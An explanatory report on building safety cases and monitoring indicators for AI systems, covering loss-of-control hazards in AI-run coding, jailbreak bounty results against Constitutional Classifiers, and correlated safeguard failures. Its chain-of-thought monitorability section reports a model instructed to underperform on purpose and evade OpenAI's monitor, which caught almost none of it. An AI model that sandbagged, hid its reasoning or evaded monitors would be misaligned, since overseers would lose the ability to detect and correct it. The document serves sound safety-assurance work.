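Carlucci and colleagues, a team from the University of Oxford and SaferAI with two independent researchers, examined what such methods would reveal about a company whose own AI agents write much of its code. They based a generic, hypothetical company on public documents, mainly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and assumed it already had monitoring, human code review, restricted execution environments and incident response. They defined loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

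Alongside the STPA, the team ran a related method on the published safety frameworks to look for duties without an owner. They found four: keeping the agent's access policy up to date, assessing catastrophic risk and writing the quarterly summaries, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents to the regulator. California's SB 53 requires the risk assessment, the summaries and the incident reports. The frameworks also name an executive who may approve temporary deployment before an audit is complete, but nobody who may withdraw it. The team notes that these owners may exist inside the companies. The finding still matters for a safety case, because a claim that "the company can pause the model" is hard to believe if no one can say who would do it.

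The STPA produced about 250 ways control could fail, which the team condensed into about 30 general types, all traceable to eight hazards. The study separately lists several operating measures that an auditor could track over time. It does not assign these measures to hazards, so the pairing below is just one reasonable reading.

| Hazard in the study | Sign that people could track |
|---|---|
| The agent has more permissions than its task needs | Number and age of permission and sandbox exceptions |
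| The agent's output goes into use without an effective independent check | Volume of agent-written changes relative to reviewers' capacity; review quality in a sample |
| Automated tools alone filter monitoring data before a person sees it | None named |
| Safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy | Monitoring coverage; drift in alert thresholds |
| People give the agent a problem beyond what they validated it for | None named |
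| The agent works faster than overseers can detect and intervene | Time from alert to intervention |
| The agent influences the tests, monitors or training data used to judge it | None named |
| Dependencies prevent a safe rollback or shutdown | None named |

A company could easily fill some of the gaps. It might count failed shutdown drills for the last row and, for the row above, measure the share of safety tests that the agent itself wrote. Each measure would still need a threshold, an exposure and a claim before it became an indicator.

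The last part of the study uses the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a bad outcome even when nothing has failed. The first pattern it describes is practical drift, in which safeguards gradually loosen in use and nobody notices because no accident has happened yet. Staff grant exceptions and don't withdraw them, and they delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The volume of code grows, but the review rules stay the same. Each decision is sensible by itself, but they all respond to the same pressures and reduce the safety margin.

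Multiplying the failure probabilities of two safeguards in a bow tie assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If one group in the company sets the permissions, the review rules and the alert thresholds, and relaxes all three in a busy quarter, the calculated probability that both safeguards fail will be too low.

The other patterns are more specific to AI. When the company replaces the model, the monitor is still calibrated to the old one. Over months, reviewers come to judge the agent's new code against tests and documentation that the agent wrote. They also read the agent's explanation before or alongside the code, so they tend to confirm the stated intent without checking what the code does. Monitoring may come too late to help reviewers. According to the public accounts the team used, OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but review follows about 30 minutes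 later, by which time a colleague may already have merged the change.

Carlucci and colleagues did not use bow-tie diagrams in this work because a bow tie needs an identifiable triggering event, and gradual loss of control may not have one. Their results can still go into a bow tie as conditions that weaken several safeguards together, but someone then has to decide how much loss of control counts as the top event.

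The evidence behind this detailed analysis is limited. FRAM depends on watching how people actually work, but the team relied on public documents, which describe how work is supposed to go, and did not confirm that any of the four patterns occurs in practice. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that adapts to evade its monitors. The team used a language model to help generate the candidate scenarios and patterns, and warns that this can skew what gets considered. The result is best used as a set of hazards to check against a real company's controls.

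### Writing the incompleteness into the case

However a team builds its list of hazards, the safety case should include a claim about how complete the list is. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that a hazard analysis can count as complete and valid if suitably qualified and experienced people followed appropriate methods. This requirement is reasonable, but the claim that a team met it is about the process. That claim could be true even if major hazards were missing from the list, and hardly anything observed in operation would count against it.

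Alternatively, the safety case can make a claim about the hazards missing from the list, worded so that incidents can contradict it. For the school tutor, the claim might read as follows (the figures are invented):

```
Claim: The tutor is safe enough for use in secondary schools
  Argument: the company controls the listed hazards, and unlisted
            ones are rare and do limited harm
    Claim 1: Each listed hazard is under control
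    Claim 2: Incidents that fit no listed hazard occur at most
             once in 10,000 sessions
      Evidence: analysis by two methods; a pilot in six schools
      Defeater: staff report only what they have a category for
      Defeater: a school has connected the tutor to another system
      Defeater: pupils in the pilot knew that staff were watching
    Claim 3: Staff can suspend the tutor within an hour, whatever
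             the cause
```

The safety case includes Claim 3 because some recovery measures work against hazards nobody has identified. Operators can use an off switch, for example, without knowing what caused the problem. Such general measures deserve more weight in a safety case when the list of hazards is uncertain.

Claim 2 needs an indicator of surprise. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), an article on self-driving cars, proposes tracking how often surprises occur. Software engineers have long used the number of bugs found each week in a similar way, to judge whether a program is ready to ship. A surprise here is a gap in the requirements or something in the environment that the designers did not know about, not a plain design error. Someone therefore has to analyse each incident before counting it, and people have to look for surprises, including odd behaviour that did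 no harm. A rising rate may mean that the product has got worse or that its environment has changed.

Indicators on ordinary claims can also reveal a missing hazard, as *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains. If the taxiing aircraft leaves its allowed band more often while the markings, the controller and every safeguard perform as stated, an unlisted hazard is probably the cause.

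Both the rate of surprises and their share of all incidents are worth recording, because the share can fall even when the hazard list is no better. If three of 20 incidents fit no listed hazard in the autumn and three of 60 in the spring, the share falls from 15% to 5%. Surprises are just as frequent as before, but incidents from listed hazards have risen from 17 to 57.

### Three incidents out of twenty

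Suppose schools report 20 incidents with the tutor in one term of 50,000 sessions, and three of them fit no listed hazard. Claim 2 allows five such incidents in that many sessions, so the indicator is within its threshold. If staff classified the three incidents correctly, they prove that the list was incomplete. The three are 15% of the reported incidents, but with so few incidents the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%.

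The company investigates and adds the new hazards to its list. It now wants to know how often incidents will still fall outside the list, but the 15% describes only the old one. The Good-Turing estimate is a better guide. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for undiscovered species, traces the estimate to Alan Turing's work breaking Enigma codes. If many kinds have turned up only once, there are probably others of similar rarity that have not turned up yet.

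Applied only to kinds that were missing from the list when term began, the same three incidents give very different answers.

| The three unlisted incidents | Kinds seen once | Estimated share of later incidents that the updated list still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Three different kinds | 3 | 3/20 = 15% |
| Two of one kind, one of another | 1 | 1/20 = 5% |
| All of one kind | 0 | 0/20 = 0% |

In the first row, the expected share of surprises is still about 15% after the company has added three hazards, because each was probably rare and listing it lowers the share only slightly. The last row offers only limited reassurance. If other unlisted kinds made up 10% of all incidents, there would still be a 12% chance of seeing none of them in a sample of 20.

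All three estimates are imprecise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the method's worst-case squared error at about 0.61 divided by the sample size, which for 20 incidents means a typical error of up to 17 percentage points. The estimate also depends on how finely staff sort the incidents. If they label three different surprises "pupil misuse", it drops from 15% to zero although nothing has changed in the schools. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) uses the same estimate to measure how much of a system's operating conditions its data leave uncovered, and shows that merging categories can only make the uncovered part look smaller. The company should therefore decide what counts as a separate kind of incident before the term starts.

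The estimate is a probability and does not give the number of unseen hazards, a distinction that *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) explains. An estimate of 15% could come from one fairly common hazard or from fifty rare ones. The related Good-Toulmin estimate predicts how many new kinds of hazard will appear in further observations. For the first row, it predicts about three in the next 20 incidents. It can become unstable once the new sample is larger than the old one, so the company cannot use it for the next 200 incidents.

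Neither formula accounts for severity, and the worst hazard may also be among the rarest. Both assume that later incidents will resemble earlier ones, which would no longer be true if the model version changed or a trick spread through a school. Both also use only the incidents somebody noticed.

### Starting from hazards or from the model's properties

Safety engineers and AI researchers disagree about how much of a safety case should rest on a list of hazards. Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for frontier AI have borrowed the name from older industries but left out much of the method. In their view, these cases mostly justify deployment after the fact. The developer tests a finished model, finds no dangerous behaviour and concludes that it is safe. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of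 harm, and the tests confirm this. An equivalent case for AI would cover the choice of training data and methods, the residual risk that someone has formally accepted, and the rest of the model's life until the developer withdraws it.

They also object to counting only catastrophes. They ask whether a developer who gives a model a badly specified goal has caused a hazardous event only once the damage reaches billions of dollars. A case that starts from hazards can include smaller harms, which, unlike catastrophes, produce enough incidents to learn from.

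The criticism by Feakins and colleagues is a little broad. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), one of the founding papers they criticise, briefly discusses the whole life of a system, as they acknowledge, and says developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Their own example, a CBRN capability, is also closer than expected to the approach they criticise, because it is a property of a model and not an event.

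Arguing from a system's properties avoids much of the need to list hazards. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives as an example the claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". If that were true, nobody would need to foresee what people might try to do with the system. Even a narrower claim, such as that the model cannot help an expert design a pathogen, would rule out every path to harm that depends on that ability, including paths nobody has identified. It would also give critics something specific to challenge.

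External reviewers challenged Google DeepMind's case that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue its own aims covertly. The case treated a lack of either stealth or situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) as enough to show this. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that a model with stealth alone could still cause severe harm, because someone might supply the missing information in its prompt, and recommends requiring that the model lack both. The reviewers also found the top claim, that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, broader than the supporting argument, which concerned scheming in one internal setting.

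*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adds a defeater that testing the model alone cannot remove. Tools, memory and accumulated context might give the deployed system stealth that the tested model lacked. The paper rates this defeater as high in severity and unresolved, and finds a strong case for dropping the inability branch and relying on controls. Claims about properties therefore still face the problem of open-ended use, because the ways of eliciting an ability cannot be fully listed any more than the routes to harm can.

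The choice of starting point also determines what a developer can monitor. A hazard-based case supports indicators that change during operation, such as how often causes and top events occur, failures of safeguards when needed, the age of permission exceptions, and surprises. A property-based case mainly supports indicators based on capability test scores, with a threshold set below the dangerous level. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares AI companies' published policies, developers typically run such tests before deployment, during training and after deployment. Between tests, the main operational indicator is a confirmed case of the model doing something the claim rules out. One case breaches the indicator, but months without one are weak evidence for the claim, since few users may have tried to make the model do it.

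Hazards are the better starting point for a developer that wants continuous warning. A claim that the system is unable to do something can then remove particular branches from the hazard map for as long as tests support the claim, provided the tests include the tools and memory that the deployed system will have. The developer should still map those branches, because a new model version can bring them back.

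## Making claims about safeguards that are trained

The manufacturer of a boiler's pressure valve specifies the pressure at which it opens and how much steam it can release. Engineers know the main ways it fails, such as sticking shut or leaking. An operator can test it on a bench, refit it and expect much the same behaviour until the next inspection. Failure records from thousands of identical valves support a claim about its integrity.

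The school tutor depends on its filter and on its own training to refuse harmful requests. Both are learned safeguards, whose behaviour comes from training. It is much harder to support the claim that the filter is effective than to support the same claim about the valve.

Nobody can write down in full what the filter should do. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, a method from the University of York, use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and the requirements they manage to state. Developers often use training data in place of the missing requirements, which is a problem for rare events such as accidents. Outside standards are of limited help because, according to Ziosi and colleagues, most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models.

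Anthropic came closer to a specification with the classifiers described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The company wrote a "constitution", a list of rules that, for example, permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. It then used a language model to generate examples from the rules and trained the classifiers on them. Anyone can check the rules, but what the classifiers block may still differ from what the rules forbid.

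Users adapt to a filter, so its integrity, unlike a valve's, depends on who is trying to get past it. A filter with an excellent record on ordinary requests can start failing once somebody posts a way around it.

A bench test reproduces the pressure in the boiler quite closely, but a set of test requests covers only what its writers thought of. The evidence also goes out of date when a filter is retrained, because the result is in effect a new device. Retraining the model it guards can matter just as much. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a detector that reads the guarded model's activations, the numbers the model computes while composing an answer. A new version of the model computes different numbers, so the developer has to test the detector again even if the detector hasn't changed.

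### How AMLAS builds the argument

AMLAS has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate several of them with a self-driving car. Scoping starts from a hazard and produces a requirement written without reference to machine learning. In this example, the car must identify pedestrians in their correct position when it is 50 metres from a crossing. The next stage makes this measurable. A performance requirement might be to detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and a robustness requirement to do so whatever their pose and in any lighting the car will encounter.

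In the data stage, the examples are checked for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting kidney failure that doctors would use for both men and women, although 93.6% of its training data came from male patients. After training, people working independently of the developers verify the model on data not used in its development. In the deployment stage, the operator also monitors the assumptions behind the evidence. For example, if one assumption is daylight, the car measures the light and hands control to the driver when it gets too dark. This stage is repeated for every update.

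*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the full process to a pedestrian emergency braking system and notes that it produces 34 pieces of evidence. That is a lot of documentation for one component, but most of it covers questions that a reviewer would ask anyway.

AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples, especially classifiers. The school filter fits that description well, but the tutor's refusal behaviour fits it less well because the tutor writes open-ended text and may have learned partly by reinforcement. Hawkins and colleagues think the stages on requirements and data could still help with such models. Their examples of robustness mostly concern conditions such as light, blur and faulty sensors, so a safety case for a filter needs a separate claim about people trying to defeat the filter.

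### Five claims in place of one

For the school filter, this approach replaces "the filter is effective" with five claims that can each turn out false. The figures are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Likely defeater |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm definition:** two reviewers using the written rules agree on at least 95% of requests | Separate labels for the same 500 requests | The rules omit a harm, so the reviewers agree on the wrong answer |
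| **Test performance:** the filter stops at least 97% of harmful requests in an unseen test set | Results on data kept apart from development | Developers tuned the filter on the test set |
| **Match with use:** the test set covers the topics and languages that pupils use | Comparison with a random sample of real requests | Pupils have changed how they write since the sample |
| **Determined attempts:** no tester finds a method that works on most harmful topics within 100 hours | Paid attacks by outsiders | Real attackers have more skill, time or software than the testers |
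| **Current version:** these results come from the filter, settings and tutor now in use | Version records and repeated tests | An update after the tests |

Every other figure depends on the harm definition, but people tend to give it little attention. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of a model that reads retinal scans. Its error rate was 30% lower, in relative terms, when researchers scored it against labels that three specialists had agreed on after discussion rather than against the specialists' majority vote. The school filter's miss rate could similarly change if the company hired different reviewers.

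The definition also has to specify how much help counts as harm. Sharma and colleagues collected 113 reports from people trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the questions when an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give, but none contained answers to more than five when it needed similar detail.

Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts based on techniques absent from the classifiers' training. The guarded model blocked about 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. In a random sample of ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. Measuring refusals of ordinary requests is essential because a filter could stop every harmful request by blocking everything. An early prototype refused about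 44% of ordinary traffic.

An average can also hide a weak spot. In the attacks on that prototype, four reports succeeded against the hardest question and more than 30 against the easiest, so it is safer to make a separate performance claim for each kind of harm.

Tuning on the test set is the usual defeater of claims about test performance, and it is easy to miss even in good work. Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of detectors, and they used the same test set to choose the weighting that minimised successful attacks and to report the result. Equal weighting did nearly as well for their best pair, so the reuse probably made little difference, but AMLAS would require fresh data for the final figure.

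Tests can be harder or easier than real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a benchmark built from cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the benchmark's error rates do not represent average traffic. A test set can also be too easy if it leaves out what pupils have recently started doing. Real traffic provides a partial check. Cunningham and colleagues ran their newest classifiers in the background on a month of real traffic and found that they would have refused 0.05% of queries. This is good evidence about needless refusals but little evidence about missed harm, because nobody knew how many harmful requests the month contained.

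### What happened when people tried hard

The miss rate per request is a poor measure of the risk from a persistent attacker. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In one of its tests, OpenAI therefore gives the attacker a budget of attempts and counts the model as successful only if it never gives unsafe help.

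The worst outcome is a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most harmful questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for one in the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a report. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). No reported jailbreak got the prototype to answer all ten questions, even with half the detail an unguarded model would give.

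That was the prototype with the 44% refusal rate. Anthropic then built versions that were practical to use, and Sharma and colleagues noted that the testers had not targeted the improved system. Cunningham and colleagues later had testers attack a more practical system of the same generation. This time the testers found four universal jailbreaks, which drew out answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's, after an average of 27 hours each. The 2025 result did not hold for the later system, so the claim about the current version needs its own evidence.

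Cunningham and colleagues then tested three successors. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
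| One classifier that reads each answer together with its request | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Production system: an activation detector, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the production system were as weak as the previous generation, testers would find 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The comparison is also imperfect because the systems guarded different models and the third test used different questions and rewards. The table best supports the claim that testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system without finding a universal jailbreak.

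Even that claim has a defeater, and there is a precedent for it. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the system in the third row, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A safety case should therefore state who did the testing and what resources they had.

Evading a classifier may also reduce the capability an attacker gets from the model. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two evasion methods affected the model's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with the other. However, the difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

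One report in the 2025 programme looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic investigated. The classifier had recognised the harmful answer, but a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) afterwards. The safeguard was effective but not properly in place. Retraining the classifier would not have fixed the error, so a developer needs to test the classifier's connection to the product separately.

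### When two safeguards share a weakness

Suppose the filter misses 10% of harmful requests and the tutor's refusal training also fails on 10%. Both fail on 1% of harmful requests if the failures are independent, but on 10% if they fail on exactly the same requests. A safety case that assumes independence could therefore understate the joint failure rate by a factor of ten, even if both 10% figures are correct.

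Reliability engineers often handle this with the beta-factor model. It divides each safeguard's failures into a share, β, that comes from a common cause and disables both safeguards at once, and a remainder that occurs independently. If each safeguard fails with probability *q*, then approximately:

Pr(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With *q* at 10% and β at 20%, this gives 0.02 + 0.08² = 0.0264, or about 2.6%. The common cause accounts for 2 of the 2.6 percentage points, so adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would reduce the figure only to about 2.05%. Three independent safeguards would all fail on 0.1% of requests.

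Learned safeguards can share a weakness for many reasons. The same company may train them on the same examples, from the same base model and with the same definition of harm. Repeated use of one model has a similar problem. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that must be 80% accurate and takes the majority verdict over several consecutive camera frames. If errors were independent across five frames, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. But a detector that misses a person in a dark coat in one frame will probably miss the same person in the next.

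To estimate the common part, the company can run the same harmful requests through each safeguard separately and record both verdicts. If each misses 200 out of 2,000 and the misses are independent, both would be expected to miss about 20 of the same requests. A count of about 53 would imply a β of roughly 20%. Ordinary logs are not enough, because requests that the filter blocks never reach the tutor.

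Often it is simpler to measure the pair directly. Sharma and colleagues did this with a sample of prompts from the attack programme, adding one safeguard at a time:

| Safeguards in place | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and a classifier on requests | 2% |
| Refusal training and classifiers on requests and answers | 0.5% |

The classifier on answers stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that had got past the other safeguards. A safety case can use that figure without assuming that the safeguards fail independently, because it was measured on the attacks that the last safeguard has to stop. The figure of 16% with no safeguards looks surprisingly low. Sharma and colleagues think this is because many testers had altered their questions so much to get past the classifiers that the answers no longer contained the harmful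 information.

Cunningham and colleagues looked for detectors with different weaknesses. On about 7,000 exchanges from people attacking the system, the activation detector's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the activation detector with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. Correlated scores are only indirect evidence that detectors miss the same attacks, but these results suggest that combining two safeguards that work in different ways is better than duplicating a good one.

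Two problems remain with any estimate of β. Attackers look for requests that both safeguards miss, so the share of failures common to both will be larger for attackers than for ordinary users. And if the harm definition leaves something out, neither safeguard will have learned to stop it and the people labelling the test set won't count it as a miss, so the estimate will omit a failure that the whole system shares.

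### When the monitor is itself a model

Reading requests until 400 harmful ones turn up is slow, so the school company may use a language model as the grader. The filter's indicator then depends on the grader's errors as well as the filter's. Suppose the grader records 16 misses in 400 harmful requests, or 4%, which is within the threshold of 5%. If it recognises only 80% of the real misses and raises no false alarms, the true number is about 20, exactly at the threshold. If it recognises only 60%, the true number is about 27, or nearly 7%, and the breach goes unnoticed.

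The safety case therefore needs a further claim, for example that the grader recognises at least 90% of the filter's misses. The evidence would come from people labelling a random sample of requests, including ones that the grader had passed. Another model could do some of this labelling, but it might make the same mistakes as the grader, so people still have to read some of the requests themselves.

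Graders can also overstate harm. Sharma and colleagues used language models to award points for each piece of harmful information in an answer. Some long answers scored highly through sheer volume, and the team believed that many answers scored much higher than their usefulness warranted. They concluded that the evaluation, not the classifiers, was the weakest component attackers had found.

### When the model becomes harder to monitor

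Many monitors of AI agents read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. A claim about such a monitor also depends on the monitored model, because the monitor can only find what the model writes down. Carlucci and colleagues identified replacing the monitored model as a risk, and OpenAI has since published measurements of what can happen when a company does so.

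OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, OpenAI measured this by having Astra perform a task and having GPT-5.6 Sol, as the monitor, answer a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. OpenAI varied what the monitor could read and checked its answers against a grader's labels.

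A monitor that read only the chain of thought and one that read everything both did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes the decline mostly to shorter chains of thought, some empty or nearly empty, that left out the evidence the monitors needed. A monitor that read only actions and final answers did better on Astra, but the reason was not always reassuring. In one test, it did better because Astra hid a violation less skilfully than Sol.

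OpenAI then instructed the models to misbehave and conceal it. The results depended heavily on the kind of misbehaviour and on what the monitor could read:

| Astra's instructions | What the monitor read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions on dangerous knowledge badly and avoid detection | Chain of thought | Caught under 11% of cases, against nearly 100% for Sol |
| The same | Everything, using the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor | Caught almost none, for either model |
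| Attack a decoy system, with a notice that a monitor reads the reasoning | Chain of thought | Caught far fewer than the 100% it caught without the notice |
| The same | Everything | Caught every successful attack |
| Solve a hard mathematics problem secretly during a coding task | Everything | Detected every time |

The claim that "the monitor detects misbehaviour" is therefore too broad to be true or false. There is good evidence for the narrower claim that a monitor with full access detects attacks on a decoy, but the evidence contradicts the claim that OpenAI's production monitor detects deliberate underperformance. A model that can underperform unnoticed could also make tests of its capabilities look reassuring, and other parts of a safety case may rely on those tests.

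Astra was following instructions in these tests, so the results show what it can do, not how often it would do it unprompted. The decoy test is a partial exception, because OpenAI told Astra only that a monitor was reading its reasoning and did not ask it to hide anything. The mathematics result also gives some reassurance, because OpenAI found no sign that Astra can disguise lengthy reasoning as something else. The danger may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little written reasoning.

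That limit may not hold for long. AISI estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. It warned that Astra may have been trained on some of the problems, which would inflate the estimate. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

Lower monitorability also makes other readings harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring raised about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol. Astra may behave better, as OpenAI's other alignment tests suggest, but flags would also halve with no change in behaviour if the monitor's detection rate fell from 90% to 45%. A count of flags can therefore support a claim about the model only alongside a current estimate of the detection rate.

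According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers had already co-authored a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". Outside experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent set by its architecture, a looped Transformer (Fortune, 2026). They feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. A developer's choice of architecture is therefore a possible defeater for a safety case that relies on reading that reasoning.

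OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. To enforce such a limit, it would have to choose the monitor, tests and detection rate that define it, preferably before training the next model.

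## Choosing indicators and justifying the choice

The school company has to choose what to measure to check the claim that a filter stops at least 95% of harmful requests. Staff could count refusals, flagged requests, complaints from teachers or successful attacks by paid testers, and the logs probably contain some of these already. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, criticise approaches that depend on whatever monitored information "happens to be available" or on engineering judgement alone. They identify ways the safety argument could fail in operation and use those to choose what to monitor.

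### From a claim to an indicator

A team can adapt their method by asking four questions about each claim:

1. What would make the claim false?
2. What trace would that leave?
3. Would the trace appear before any harm?
4. Can people measure it reliably?

The answers to the first question are defeaters. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy go through the argument piece by piece, including its evidence, context and assumptions, and ask which foreseeable events could defeat each piece. They call each answer a "challenge claim", and they call whatever would show that a challenge has come true "counter-evidence". Every challenge is hypothetical before launch, and the purpose of monitoring is to detect when one comes true.

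Their example is a self-driving car whose object detection software must meet a safety requirement, SR1. The argument that it does relies on test results and on how engineers developed the software. The test results support the argument only if the tests cover the conditions on the road and the test vehicle resembles the one on sale. The following are four of the challenges they found, with the monitoring they derived.

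| Challenge | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The software performs worse on the road than SR1 requires | Missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet | Rate more than 10% above the rate in tests |
| Road conditions differ from those predicted | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images outside the range of the test set |
| The vehicle has changed since the tests | Changes to sensors, processors and other parts | Notice of a change |
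| The software has changed since deployment | Software version in use | Any version without approval |

Suppose, with invented figures, that SR1 allows five missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles and the car missed two in tests. The trigger is then 2.2. A car that misses 2.3 still meets SR1, but its test results no longer describe it well, and the operator has time to find out why. With a trigger at five, the operator would learn of the problem only when the car had failed to meet the requirement. A missed pedestrian also doesn't necessarily lead to a collision, because the car may have another way to detect people.

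The fourth question is harder to answer because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian does not record the miss, and Hawkins and Ryan Conmy do not explain how the operator would find out about it. People could review random video, or software could compare the camera's detections with another sensor's, but either method would find only some of the misses. If the review finds half of them, a true rate of four would be measured as two, the same as the rate in the tests. Comparing the two rates works only if the operator finds about the same share of misses on the road as engineers found in testing.

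Other traces are easier to measure and appear earlier. Images outside the range of the test set can appear before the car has failed to detect anyone. The equivalent for the school filter is the share of requests in languages missing from its test set. A rise in that share would cast doubt on the claim that the tests match real use. Ordinary language-detection software can measure the share, though less reliably for very short or mixed-language requests.

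Like hazard analysis, the method can only address a defeater that somebody has thought of. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy demonstrate it on a simplified example but leave testing the resulting monitors in operation to later work. The method's main advantage is that it records the reason for each measure, which lets a reviewer point to a particular omission.

### Leading and lagging pairs

Chemical plants have used indicators for much longer than AI companies have. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide by Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the Chemical Industries Association, recommends a leading and a lagging indicator for every critical "risk control system", such as inspection and maintenance or the procedure for changing the plant. It calls this "dual assurance".

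The team starts with the lagging indicator. It writes down the outcome the control should deliver and counts the times the control fails to deliver it. It then identifies the actions that must go right to deliver the outcome and bases the leading indicator on routine checks of those actions. For example, if the control is meant to stop tanks from overfilling, the lagging indicator might be the number of times a tank exceeded its maximum level, and the leading indicator might be the share of level alarms that staff tested on schedule.

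In HSE's sense, an event is lagging if it shows that an important control failed, even if it injures no one and causes no leak. A harmful request that gets past the school filter is therefore a lagging event for the filter, even if the tutor refuses to answer it, and a leading event for harm to pupils. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, regards the distinction between leading and lagging as problematic for such measures. A safety case can avoid most of the confusion by stating which event an indicator is meant to precede.

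A pair of leading and lagging indicators is most informative when one looks good and the other looks bad. If staff test every alarm on time but tanks still overfill, they may be testing the wrong thing, or operators may be ignoring the alarms. If the tests are months late but no tank has overfilled, the control may have weakened without any consequence yet. For the school filter, the leading indicator could be the share of updates that passed the full test set before release, and the lagging indicator could be how many sampled harmful requests the filter missed.

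UK pipeline industry guidance, in slides from UKOPA (2025), is to set the indicator at the earliest point of deviation, using the lowest detectable event, such as overfilling, low flow or excessive corrosion. Early deviations are more common than accidents, but many would never have led to one. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, cautions that leading metrics do not predict the future, though they give people a reason to look and some time to do so.

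### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit when a distillation tower flooded with hydrocarbons and the pressure rose too high. The contents shot up out of a vent stack. The explosions killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people, many of them in or around work trailers near the stack, according to *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion*, a summary by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board.

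Carolyn Merritt, the board's chair, said in a speech that BP frequently assessed risks at its refineries but concentrated on personal safety, not process safety (Claims Journal, 2007). Personal safety covers falls and similar accidents that usually hurt one worker at a time, while process safety is about keeping dangerous substances and pressures under control.

A good personal safety record is weak evidence of process safety. IChemE gives the example of the lost-time injury rate, which counts injuries that keep people off work and cannot show whether a process safety problem is developing. Better boots and handrails reduce that rate but don't affect the liquid level in a distillation tower, so a refinery's injury figures could improve every year while an explosion became more likely.

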